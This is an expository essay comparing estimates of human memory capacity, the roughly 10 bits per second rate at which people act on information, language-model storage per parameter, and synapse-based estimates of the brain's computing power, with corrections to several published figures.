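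The rest is arithmetic. Bartol and colleagues spaced the sizes so that an observer could assign a spine to the right one 69 percent of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception. This makes each size about 17 percent larger than the one below it (2 × 0.083 × 1.015 = 0.168). The number of such steps in a 60-fold range is

log 60 ÷ log 1.168 ≈ 26,

and choosing among 26 alternatives takes log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. The 69 percent threshold is generous, since a memory that often confuses neighboring values does not deliver its full nominal capacity. If sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and the errors follow a bell curve, the standard formula for a noisy channel gives between 3 and 4 bits.

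Bartol and colleagues present 26 as a minimum, because errors in measuring the spines would make the pairs look less alike than they are. Multiplying the same figure by the number of synapses in a human brain, however, gives an upper bound on what the synapses store. This assumes that every synapse can take any strength independently of the others, and Zheng and Meister point out that many of those combinations would not make a working brain. It also assumes that the brain can read every strength exactly. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* distinguishes what an ideal observer could learn by inspecting each synapse from what a network can store and then safely retrieve through its own impulses. The difference could be large. A synapse that releases its transmitter on one impulse in ten needs about 1,300 impulses before its average response is precise to 8.3 percent.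 At one impulse a second, that takes about 22 minutes, while a person can recall a name in about a second.

In another respect the bound may be too low, because it counts only the strengths of synapses. The brain also grows new synapses, whose locations can carry information. If each synapse could connect to any of 1,000 nearby cells, its location would add about 10 bits to the 5 bits in its strength, tripling the total.

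Memories might also be stored outside synapses. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* collects evidence against synaptic storage. Most spines in the hippocampus last only about two weeks, and fruit flies that learn as larvae to avoid an odor still avoid it after metamorphosis, even though the relevant synapses break down during the process. The paper's proposal that neurons store memories through the way they read their DNA is speculative. If it is right, memory would not be limited to 5 × 10¹⁴ bits.

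### Testing what people retain

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, estimated memory from people's performance on tests rather than from the brain's hardware. He used his own and others' experiments, in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. After a delay of minutes to days, the experimenters tested them, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which detect memories too faint for a person to recall unaided. Often a second group took the same test without having studied the material, and the difference between the groups showed how much the first had learned from it. Landauer converted the amount remembered into bits and divided by the time spent studying. According to Merkle, the result was close to 2 bits a second for every kind of material.

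The conversion into bits is easiest to follow for pictures. In Landauer's model, which *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* describes, memory gives each picture a random code *b* bits long, and people make errors when two pictures share a code. Suppose someone has seen *n* pictures and then has to choose between an old one and a new one. The old picture always matches a stored code. The new one matches some stored code by accident with probability

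*p* = 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵇ)ⁿ.

When that happens the person has to guess, and guesses wrong half the time, so the error rate is *p*/2.

The psychologist Lionel Standing showed people 10,000 pictures over three days, each for several seconds. According to the review *Visual memory*, they still scored better than 90 percent a week later. An error rate of 10 percent means that *p* is 0.2, which for 10,000 pictures requires codes of 15.5 bits. At five seconds a picture, people would have stored about 3 bits a second, which is close to Landauer's rate. A score of 80 percent would still require 14.3 bits, so the estimate depends little on the exact score.

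*Visual memory* concludes from such experiments that there appears to be no limit to what people can store. But 10,000 codes of 15.5 bits come to only 19 kilobytes. Each code is the least information that could explain the score. The model doesn't account for how similar the pictures are, and someone who could also tell a cup from another much like it would have to remember more.

At 2 bits a second for 16 hours a day, a person would accumulate 2.5 × 10⁹ bits in 60 years, or about 300 megabytes. Landauer also accounted for how fast people forget, and made separate estimates from how much information people need for tasks that depend on memory. The results were all around 10⁹ bits. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) made an independent estimate for language alone, adding up what an adult English speaker has learned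 about the language's sounds, words, meanings and grammar. Their total was 12.5 million bits, a little over 1% of 10⁹ bits, and most of it was for the meanings of words. Spread over 18 years, this is nearly 2,000 bits a day, which a person would take about 16 minutes to store at Landauer's rate.

The journal that published Landauer's paper later carried a response, *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988). In the same issue, Landauer insisted on the distinction in the title of his own piece, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). A test of what people have learned cannot detect unused capacity. Landauer had suggested in 1986 that people retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain has much more hardware capacity than they need for storage, so his estimate of 10⁹ bits does not contradict the much higher synapse count.

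Merkle found the estimate persuasive but noted that it leaves out working memory and skills such as riding a bicycle, and is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. He still inferred that engineers could build a device with human abilities using little more hardware than existed in 1988, if they knew how to organize it. The estimate supports this inference only for storage, since a few hundred megabytes was a modest amount of disk space even then. It does not cover how fast a machine would have to process what it stored.

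### A limit from the rate of intake

Zheng and Meister set a ceiling on memory without testing retention. They reason that the information in a brain must come from the genes or through the senses. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ bases at 2 bits each, so the genes can contribute at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.8 gigabytes, even if every base controlled a different feature of the brain's wiring. For the senses, Zheng and Meister apply their rate of 10 bits per second day and night for 100 years:

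10 × 3.15 × 10⁹ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁰ bits,

or just under 4 gigabytes. They describe this as learning at the limit of a champion at memorizing playing cards. The champion's measured rate was nearer 18 bits per second, which gives 7 gigabytes. Even 50 bits per second, the highest rate they list, gives only 20.

By contrast, 5 × 10¹⁴ bits is 62.5 terabytes, which Zheng and Meister round to about 50. That is more than 10,000 times what genes and senses together supply at 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister conclude that the brain has plenty of room to store information inefficiently, for example in many copies. A limit on information also does not limit the space needed to store it. Someone who works out the multiplication table and then memorizes it has learned nothing that the rules of arithmetic did not already imply, but still needs space to store the answers.

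The ceiling holds only if 10 bits per second covers everything that leaves a lasting trace. People might also learn a great deal from what they see without being able to report any of it. In response, Zheng and Meister cite an experiment in which kittens were raised among vertical stripes. The kittens saw edges only within about 20 degrees of vertical, a range of 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their visual cortex partly reorganized. Even if the cortex had adapted perfectly, it would have learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, from the narrower range. Zheng and Meister argue that other regularities, such as the typical mix of colors, take just as few bits to learn. Natural scenes have much the same statistics in every part of the visual field, so the brain can learn them once and apply them everywhere.

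This is a good answer for the early stages of vision, where the brain adapts to general properties of images, but it does not show that unconscious learning always requires so little information. A few statistics cannot capture the details that distinguish one face or voice from another. Language is better evidence for Zheng and Meister's view than the kittens are. Speakers cannot explain much of what they know about their language, yet at 10 bits per second it would take them only about two weeks to acquire the 12.5 million bits that Mollica and Piantadosi estimate.

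The rate of 10 bits per second measures what people can use in a task, and nobody has shown that it also limits what changes their synapses. The senses gather about 10⁹ bits per second. If one millionth of that changed the synapses, the lifetime total would be 3 × 10¹² bits, which is a hundred times Zheng and Meister's figure of 3 × 10¹⁰ but less than 1 percent of the synaptic capacity. Their figure is therefore a convincing upper limit on what people learn through attention, but only a plausible one for everything else.

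### Bits per parameter in a language model

A language model keeps what it learns in its parameters, adjustable numbers that roughly correspond to synaptic weights. Researchers can fill a model's memory completely, which they cannot do with a person. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models on random sequences of symbols. These have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has stored them. Suppose each symbol is one of 1,024 equally likely options, so it carries 10 bits. If a trained model gives the correct symbol a probability of one half, 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the model has stored the other 9. Morris and colleagues added up the stored bits and enlarged the dataset until the total stopped rising.

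The amount of information memorized leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter in models of up to 7 million parameters. Giving each parameter 32 binary digits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra digits stored nothing the model could use.

The number of bits a model stores per parameter varies with the material and the model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier result by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to examples with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. The table uses the highest of these rates to convert the estimates of human memory into model sizes.

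| What the estimate counts | Bits | Parameters needed at 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| An adult's knowledge of English | 1.25 × 10⁷ | 3.5 million |
| What people retain over a lifetime, from memory tests | 10⁹ | 280 million |
| 10 bits per second for 100 years | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 8 billion |
| Ten snapshots a second, all kept | 10¹³ | 3 trillion |
| The strengths of all synapses | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 140 trillion |
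| Every signal in the nervous system, all kept | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 8 × 10¹⁹ |

If the rate holds for models a thousand times larger than those Morris and colleagues filled, a model with 8 billion parameters could store the most bits that Zheng and Meister estimate a person could take in over a century. At 0.8 bits per parameter, it would need nearly 40 billion parameters. Both comparisons cover only the amount of information, and a model full of random symbols would contain nothing useful.

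The figures of 3.6 bits per parameter and 4.7 bits per synapse measure different things, so their closeness does not show that parameters and synapses store similar amounts. Bartol and colleagues counted the states that one synapse can take. The matching figure for a parameter is the 16 or 32 bits a computer uses to store it. Morris and colleagues measured what a whole network could store and retrieve, which is closer to what Landauer measured in people. For ordinary text, they also subtracted what a larger model trained on much more data could already predict, much as Landauer's method subtracts what people could answer without having seen the material.

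Dividing Landauer's 10⁹ bits by 10¹⁴ synapses gives 0.00001 bits per synapse, and Zheng and Meister's bound gives 0.0003. These figures are not comparable with the models' 3.6 bits per parameter, because the models were filled to capacity and no one has filled a person's memory. At 10 bits per second, filling 5 × 10¹⁴ bits would take 1.6 million years.

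## Measuring how fast people take in and act on information

The figure of 10 bits per second comes from a series of experiments that began soon after the engineer Claude Shannon published his theory of communication in 1948. Shannon wanted to know how much information a telephone or telegraph line could carry. Psychologists realized they could treat a person as a line too, with lamps, tones or printed words as input and key presses or speech as output. The method requires no knowledge of neurons or synapses.

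Shannon measured information by probability. As *Interactive Inference* (2025) explains, a message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so unlikely messages carry the most. The average over all the responses a person might make is the entropy,

*H*(*A*) = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*),

where *p*(*a*) is the probability of response *a*. Eight equally likely responses have an entropy of 3 bits. If one of the eight occurs 93 percent of the time and the others 1 percent each, the entropy is only 0.56 bits, because an observer can usually guess what the person will do.

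Some of the variation in a person's responses is error, which the calculation has to remove. Zheng and Meister give the formula for what remains:

*I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*).

*H*(*A*|*C*) is the uncertainty about the response that remains for an observer who knows the whole context *C*, including the correct response. It is zero for a person who never makes a mistake. For someone who presses keys at random, it equals *H*(*A*), so *I* is zero however fast they press. Errors reduce *I* more than proportionally. A person who chooses between two equally likely keys and gets 90 percent right conveys 0.53 bits per press, not 0.9. The information rate is *I* divided by the time taken.

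The calculation works only for a defined task, because without one the result depends on how finely an observer measures. In Zheng and Meister's example of someone scratching a toe, measuring in microns instead of centimeters would add about 13 bits to every position.

### Lamps, targets, tones and words

In 1952 the British psychologist W. E. Hick had people watch between two and ten lamps, which lit up in random order, and press the key that matched each one. Reaction times ran to hundreds of milliseconds and grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. The psychologist Ray Hyman repeated the experiment a year later, measured the choices in bits, and found a straight line:

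time = *a* + *b* × bits.

According to Zheng and Meister, people gained information at about 5 bits per second, and later experiments gave rates from a few bits per second to ten. Some of that spread may come from the treatment of *a*, the time that seeing and moving take regardless of the number of choices. Suppose *a* is 0.2 seconds and *b*, the time each bit adds, is also 0.2 seconds. A choice among eight lamps, which is 3 bits, then takes 0.8 seconds. The slope of the line gives a rate of 5 bits per second, but dividing the 3 bits by the whole 0.8 seconds gives 3.75.

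Paul Fitts, an American psychologist, extended the method to movement in 1954. Because a movement isn't chosen from a list of separate responses, Fitts treated the distance to a target as the signal and the target's width as the permitted noise. Moving a distance *D* to a target of width *W* is defined as log₂(2*D*/*W*) bits. Hitting a target 2 centimeters wide from 16 centimeters away counts as log₂ 16, or 4 bits, so doing it in 0.4 seconds is a rate of 10 bits per second. Practiced participants moved their forearms rapidly between targets in four different tasks, and reached 10 to 12 bits per second in each during bursts of about 20 seconds.

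Designers of computer equipment still use Fitts's measure. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for a mouse and less than 0.5 for a hands-free device. Murakami and Yamada (2023), in *Human Information Processing of the Speed of Various Movements*, object that Fitts let participants choose their own speed for each level of difficulty, so the result partly reflects that choice. The researchers set the pace in 16 of 17 conditions and found that people appear to process information differently once they make a little over three movements a second. A single rate for all speeds may therefore combine two kinds of control.

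Other experiments measured how much information people can extract from one look or one sound. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviewed experiments in which listeners identified tones from larger and larger sets. However large the set, listeners conveyed no more than about 2.5 bits per judgment, equivalent to identifying one of about six tones without error. With sixteen equally likely tones, each tone carries 4 bits, so about 1.5 bits are lost when listeners confuse one tone with another.

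Miller's figure of 2.5 bits is per judgment, so a listener who makes two judgments a second conveys 5 bits per second. Miller also distinguished bits from chunks, the familiar units into which people group what they remember. Short-term memory holds about seven chunks, however many bits each one contains. Seven random binary digits carry 7 bits and seven random decimal digits carry about 23, so the limit can't be stated as a fixed number of bits.

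Reading aloud gave much higher rates. In *Reading Rates and the Information Rate of a Human Channel*, Pierce and Karlin (1957) had people read words aloud as fast as they could. Readers made so few errors that almost all the entropy of the words counted as information. If each word is chosen at random from a list of 2,048, it carries 11 bits, so reading four words a second gives 44 bits per second. Pierce and Karlin put the human rate at 40 to 50 bits per second.

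They compared this with about 50,000 bits per second for a telephone channel and 50 million for television, and called the discrepancy "provocative". Part of the discrepancy came from waste in the channel. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that telephone systems can now keep speech intelligible at as little as 4,750 bits per second. That reduces the gap for the telephone from a factor of about 1,000 to about 100.

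### The typist

Zheng and Meister's main example is an expert typist who copies a handwritten manuscript at 120 words a minute:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

The last factor affects the answer most. English is predictable. After "th", an "e" is likely and a "q" is almost impossible. Shannon estimated in 1951, from how well people guess the next letter of a text, that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Using his limits instead of the round figure of 1 puts the typist's rate between 6 and 13 bits per second. Treating 26 letters and a space as equally likely would give log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits, per keystroke and 47.5 bits per second.

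Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, so they don't treat each letter of ordinary text as a fresh choice among 27 characters. If they did, the lower count would be wrong. A typist limited to exactly 10 bits per second could copy only about two random letters a second.

Few people type at 120 words a minute. That speed comes from a Finnish study of 136 million keystrokes by 168,000 volunteers, who averaged 51 words a minute, according to The New York Times (2024). By the same calculation, the average volunteer conveyed about 4 bits per second. The 10 bits per second conveyed by a typist at 120 words a minute is close to the best that people can do.

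### The survey

Zheng and Meister collected rates for a dozen activities, from laboratory tasks to world records in memory contests and video games.

| Activity | What the estimate counts | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key for a lamp | 2 to 10 equally likely lamps | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris | 36 placements, 3 to 4 pieces a second | about 7 |
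| Typing English | 10 characters a second, 1 bit each | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft | key presses, 1 bit each | 10 |
| Moving a hand between targets | distance divided by target width | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 2⁶⁵ arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 160 words a minute, 1 bit a character | about 13 |
| Memorizing a deck of cards | 2²²⁶ possible orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
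| Reading English | 7 to 9 letters per glance, 1 bit each | 28–45 |
| Recognizing drawings | about two of 1,000 nouns in half a second | 30–50 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | syllables | 39 |

Several entries need correcting or qualifying. The one for Tetris, a game of fitting falling pieces together, appears to be a mistake. A choice among 36 placements carries log₂ 36, or 5.2 bits, so 3.5 pieces a second would carry 18 bits per second. The published figure of 7 bits per second results from multiplying 36 by 3.5 before taking the logarithm. Even 18 is an upper limit, since a good player rarely considers all 36 placements. For the battle game StarCraft, the table gives 10 bits per second, but Zheng and Meister's text gives 16.7, based on 1,000 key presses a minute at the height of a battle. This calculation assumes 1 bit per press, a value borrowed from English that nobody measured for the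 game.

For the reading rate, the eyes are assumed to take in 7 to 9 new letters every 200 to 250 milliseconds and never go back, which works out to 336 to 540 words a minute. Xie and Alanwar give 238 words a minute as the usual speed for non-fiction, which comes to 20 bits per second. The rate for drawings is calculated by dividing by the half-second for which people saw the picture, though they could keep working out what they had seen after it vanished.

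The estimates of 39 bits per second for speaking and 13 for listening cannot both be right as they stand, because together they imply that listeners miss two-thirds of what they hear. They differ mainly in how much predictability they account for. The listening estimate uses Shannon's figure of 1 bit per character, which accounts for everything a reader can guess from spelling, grammar and meaning. Christophe Coupé and colleagues calculated the speaking estimate by multiplying syllables per second by the information in each syllable. They allowed for how well one syllable predicts the next but not for longer patterns, so they counted as information much that a listener could have guessed.

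Speaking pace accounts for the rest. The recommended rate for a comfortable presentation is 160 words a minute, and people reading aloud without pauses speak faster. At 250 words a minute and 1 bit per character, the speaker and listener would each handle 21 bits per second.

Even after these corrections, the rates range from about 5 to several tens of bits per second. Zheng and Meister say their estimates are probably reliable to within a factor of two either way, and "10 bits per second" makes sense only as an order of magnitude. This fourfold uncertainty hardly affects the comparison they care about most, which is with the senses.

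### From a billion bits to ten

Zheng and Meister estimate the input from the eye's cones, the receptors that people use in daylight. A cone's voltage varies over about 100 millivolts with noise of about 1 millivolt, and it can change about 20 times a second. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel then gives

20 × log₂(100²) ≈ 270 bits per second.

The six million cones in one eye produce 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion and divide it by 10 bits per second, their estimate of how fast people act on information. They call the resulting ratio, 10⁸, the sifting number, and think it may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

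The ratio depends on where along the visual pathway one measures the information rate. About a million nerve fibers leave the eye. Strong stimuli can drive them at 50 impulses a second, and each impulse carries about 2 bits, so the optic nerve can deliver at most 100 million bits per second. That reduces the ratio to 10⁷. Recordings from seven types of cell in the guinea pig's retina suggest a lower rate. Xie and Alanwar report a total of 875,000 bits per second for the animal's whole eye, or roughly 10⁷ bits per second for a human eye with its million fibers. On that estimate, the ratio is 10⁶.

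The estimate of 1.6 billion also assumes that every cone varies independently and uses its full range, much as a naive analysis would treat the typist's keys. In an ordinary scene, neighboring cones receive nearly the same light, so one cone's voltage largely predicts the next. Zheng and Meister describe their figure as a capacity, the most that the cones could transmit with ideal input. The typist's 10 bits per second already accounts for the predictability of English. Removing predictability from both figures would give a smaller ratio, though almost certainly still an enormous one.

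There is less evidence for the other senses, and it is older. In the 1950s Homer Jacobson estimated the ear's capacity at about 8,000 bits per second. In the 1980s Manfred Zimmermann estimated 10⁷ bits per second for vision, 10⁶ for touch, 10⁵ each for hearing and smell, and 10³ for taste. He thought that at most about 40 bits per second reach consciousness. Xie and Alanwar found no modern estimate for touch as a whole.

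### Do slow fingers explain it?

A typist's measured rate might reflect the limits of the fingers rather than the mind. Zheng and Meister address this with contests that separate looking from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, the player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded. In a record of 12.78 seconds, the American Tommy Cherry spent about 5.5 seconds looking. Taking in one of 2⁶⁵ arrangements in that time works out to 11.8 bits per second, with almost no need for fast fingers. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister said that perception, movement and language all seem to have matching limits.

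This is good evidence that fingers are not the only limit, though the player must also memorize the cube, which may be slower than seeing it. The result matters for brain implants, which some people hope will let them communicate much faster than by typing. The implants that Zheng and Meister cite are slower than an expert typist. One turns imagined handwriting into 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another decodes attempted speech at 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador suggested to Scientific American that neural engineering may never get around the limit. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, however, leaves open the possibility of a faster internal stream of plans or meanings, because every existing measurement of natural behavior used a natural body. Only experiments can determine the size of such a stream.

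### Standing, walking and catching a fall

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei raised a more serious objection, telling The New York Times that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". In 2025 he and Andrew Pruszynski published this criticism in *Nature Neuroscience*. According to Xie and Alanwar, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the control of movement, which they say uses most of the nervous system's neurons and carries most of a person's information.

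*Muscles Reduce Neuronal Information Load* used simulated bodies to estimate the least information a controller needs to produce a movement. Pointing took 68 bits per second when measured in the commands to the muscles and 223 when measured in the returning sensory signals. When the simulated body was driven by motors at the joints, like a robot, pointing took 310. Walking needed more than pointing in each case.

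These figures are 7 to 31 times the typist's rate, but they measure something different. On Fitts's measure, pointing at one of 16 places counts as 4 bits, however many commands the muscles require. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* also separates choice from execution in a single turn of a Rubik's cube. The solver chooses which face to turn, while practiced routines, reflexes and the cube's own mechanism handle grip, joint angles and corrections. On this reading, 10 bits per second is the rate of high-level choices and excludes the work of carrying them out.

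Much of that work is also predictable once the goal is known, and predictable signals carry little new information. People's responses to surprises, such as a loose paving stone, are harder to estimate. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, studied people following a moving target. They split the information shared between target and hand into a part that people could predict and a part that corrected errors. The error-correcting part increased with the difficulty of the task. This contradicts the older view, based on experiments on simple choices, such as Hick's, that people process information at a constant rate regardless of the task.

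Zheng and Meister do have one piece of evidence that unconscious control can also have a low output rate, at least for one direction of movement in an animal held in place. From published recordings of a tethered fly that tried to turn with a rotating scene, they calculated that its steering carried only 0.62 bits per second. A single neuron in the fly's visual system carries about 100 times as much information about the same motion. Nobody has made a comparable measurement for a person walking over rough ground.

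Sauerbrei called the argument for a low rate in conscious tasks "pretty airtight". The estimate of 10 bits per second is therefore well supported for typing, reading and deliberate choice, but unproven as a limit on everything the body does.

### Seeing more than one can report

Other critics point to how much detail people see. Photographic memory would be the clearest counterexample. In 1970 Charles Stromeyer and Joseph Psotka reported on a person who could look at a pattern of 10,000 random dots for two minutes and combine it from memory with another seen on a different day. Memorizing the pattern that quickly would require taking in about 83 bits per second. Zheng and Meister doubt the report because no later study has supported it, and because people with such a memory would win every memory championship. They also consider an artist who draws whole cities after a helicopter ride. If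 the artist memorized the locations of 1,000 buildings during a 45-minute flight, and which of 1,000 styles each had, the rate would be only about 4 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister reply to the point about unconscious learning by saying that the general statistics of scenes amount to a few bits. This covers only what stays in memory, and information can also affect behavior briefly without being remembered. They accept that the brain carries far more than 10 bits per second internally. They estimate that one neuron in the cortex that fires a few times a second transmits about 10 bits per second, the same rate as for the whole person. It is still unclear how much of the information carried inside the brain affects what the person does.

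### Information for whom?

The theoretical neuroscientist Romain Brette has questioned whether neuroscientists should describe neurons as coding for anything. A code needs a receiver that can read it. An experimenter who knows which lights flashed can calculate how well a cell's voltage distinguishes them, but the brain has no separate list of the lights to compare with the voltage, so it may be unable to use the correlation. Lappin and Bell (2021) make a related point about Shannon's theory in *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception*. The theory treats information as a relation between a sender and a receiver who both know the possible signals beforehand.

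This objection weakens the estimate of a billion bits at the eye more than the estimate of ten at the fingers. The figure for the cones is what an ideal observer could recover with an electrode in every cone, and it doesn't measure how much of that information the rest of the brain can read. A typist's keystrokes, by contrast, have an obvious receiver, someone who reads the page and knows the same alphabet and language.

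Behavioral estimates still depend on the analyst's list of possible signals. In George Sziklai's experiment with drawings, most people named two objects. He assumed that they chose each name from 1,000 nouns, which gives 10 bits per object and 40 bits per second. With 10,000 nouns, the same answers would have given 53 bits per second.

### What low rates were taken to show about machines

In *Living Together*, the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2017) describes the difference between people and computers using the embodiment factor, which is the computing power of a person or machine divided by the rate at which it can communicate.

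| | Computing | Communication | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 10¹⁰ FLOP/s | 10⁹ bits/s | 10 |
| Person | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 100 bits/s | 10¹⁶ |

Lawrence's 100 bits per second is rounded up from 60, an estimate of the fastest rate at which people talk or read. His 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is an estimate of what a full simulation of the brain would need, and he puts a question mark beside it. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second would give a ratio of 10¹⁴ instead of 10¹⁶. Lawrence compares a person to a racing car with a powerful engine and bicycle-width tires. He infers that people can share only a tiny fraction of what they compute, so each of them has to keep a private model of the world and of other people. This inference holds for any plausible values of the two inputs.

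The contrast with machines is less secure, because Lawrence measures communication differently for computers and for people. The computer's billion bits per second is everything its network connection can carry, while the person's 100 counts only meaningful language. If we count only the bits in a machine's answer, its ratio of computation to communication can also be high. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, performs about 10⁹ operations for every bit of its answer. On that basis, a person's ratio of 10¹⁴ is 100,000 times larger, rather than 10¹³ times, and even this compares a whole brain with a program that does one task. Computers have an advantage in communication because one machine can send another an exact copy of its internal state, but the ratio is a poor measure of that advantage.

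Zheng and Meister go further and expect machines to excel at every task people now perform, "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". They write that roads and intersections suit creatures that process 10 bits per second. Once the last human driver retires, they argue, engineers can rebuild them for machines that process kilobits per second, and people should then keep off them, as snails should keep off highways.

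Speed matters in some contests. Zheng and Meister note that StarCraft tournament organizers limit computer players to a rate of action that people can sustain. But more computing power does not by itself raise the information rate, because *I* includes only responses that fit the situation. A program that pressed keys at random a million times a second would still have an information rate of zero. Similarly, language models could write faster than any typist years before they could be trusted to get the facts right.

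The task also limits the information rate. Zheng and Meister point out that even a skilled typist conveys almost no information by copying endless repeats of one letter. Similarly, if a road requires only a few decisions a second, a faster driver has few more to make. A machine could react sooner and never tire, which may be reason enough to prefer it, but its driving could not reach kilobits per second unless the road required many more decisions. Predicting that machines will outperform people in places built for people therefore requires evidence about the quality of the machines' decisions, which bit rates and hardware trends do not provide.

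### Why a slow output can need fast computing

In the interview with The Transmitter, Meister comes close to inferring that a system with an output of 10 bits per second needs little computing. The prefrontal cortex, a region involved in decisions, has about a billion neurons, and he sees no good theory of why it needs so many to combine a few bits with memories and goals. Zheng and Meister cite much smaller systems. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons reproduces many features of simple decisions by monkeys. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories with 650,000 artificial neurons. A fruit fly flies, finds food and courts with fewer than 200,000 neurons.

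Bits per second measures how fast answers convey information, not how much computing it takes to find them. A chess player with 32 legal moves conveys at most 5 bits by choosing one, which at three minutes a move is 0.03 bits per second. A program choosing among the same moves also conveys at most 5 bits, however it makes the choice. Picking a legal move at random takes almost no computing, while examining every line of play six moves deep, with 32 choices each time, means considering 32⁶, or about a billion, positions.

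The same holds for understanding an answer. Lawrence describes a man who comes home to find his partner silent on the sofa. He knows her mother was seriously ill, and without a word he goes to make her favorite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she realizes he knows her mother has died. The sound answers little more than one yes-or-no question, but the two need detailed models of each other to communicate this way.

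A machine could in principle replace computing with memory by looking up every reply in a prepared table, but the table would be impossibly large. If English carries 1 bit of information per character, there are about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, plausible questions 100 characters long, and each would need its own entry. By comparison, the synapses of a human brain hold at most 5 × 10¹⁴ bits.

Zheng and Meister suggest that the brain might also need so many neurons, despite being so slow, because it can switch among thousands of small tasks within a fraction of a second. It has to contain the machinery for all of them, although its output at any moment comes from only one. For example, a driver who looks from the windshield to the mirror to the speedometer needs a different 10 bits from each glance and a different way of extracting them. Making tea involves about 45 such tasks.

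## Counting signals across synapses

A person's output rate does not reveal how much computing produces it, so most authors who want that figure start from the brain's parts. They estimate how many synaptic events happen each second (one impulse arriving at one synapse is one event) and how many operations a computer would need to stand in for each:

operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × average firing rate × cost per event.

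Multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 synapses per neuron, one impulse a second and one operation per synaptic event gives 10¹⁴ operations a second. The first three factors are biological facts that better instruments could settle, but the fourth is a judgment about which details of a synapse a machine can ignore.

### Five versions of one sum

Carlsmith lists nine estimates made this way, published between 1989 and 2017. The table shows five of them, by the chip designer Carver Mead, Robert Freitas, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Max Tegmark. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom asked when supercomputers would have enough raw power to match a human intellect.

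| | Synapses | Impulses per second at each | Cost per event | Published total | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mead, 1990 | 10¹⁶ | 10 | 1 "complex operation" | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ |
| Freitas, 1996 | 10¹³ | 10 | 1 bit, with 64 bits to an operation | 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 bits, with 1 bit to an operation | 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 calculation | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
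| Tegmark, 2017 | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 FLOP | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |

Mead's total is ten times too small, since his printed inputs give 10¹⁷. He may have meant 10¹⁵ synapses, which would make the total right and agree with modern counts. Bostrom only rounded his total to a power of ten. A bigger problem is the conversion from bits to operations. Freitas divided the number of bits by 64, while Bostrom counted each bit as one operation, although the number of bits in a signal does not determine how much work it takes to process. As a result, Bostrom counted 320 times as many operations per signal as Freitas.

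If every author had counted one operation per event, the totals would range from 10¹⁴ for Freitas to 10¹⁷ for Mead. That thousandfold spread comes entirely from differences in synapse counts and firing rates. Among the four authors besides Freitas, the number of operations per event varies by a factor of only 5, while synapse counts vary by a factor of 100 and firing rates by a factor of 200.

Mead, Bostrom and Kurzweil all published totals between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷, but they used the same method, so their agreement is not independent evidence for that range. Carlsmith points out that if the basic approach is wrong, none of these estimates is a good guide. The agreement is also partly accidental, because Kurzweil's synapse count was a hundredth of Mead's but his firing rate was 20 times higher. If all three had assumed one impulse a second, their totals would have been 10¹⁴ for Kurzweil, 2.5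 × 10¹⁵ for Bostrom and 10¹⁶ for Mead.

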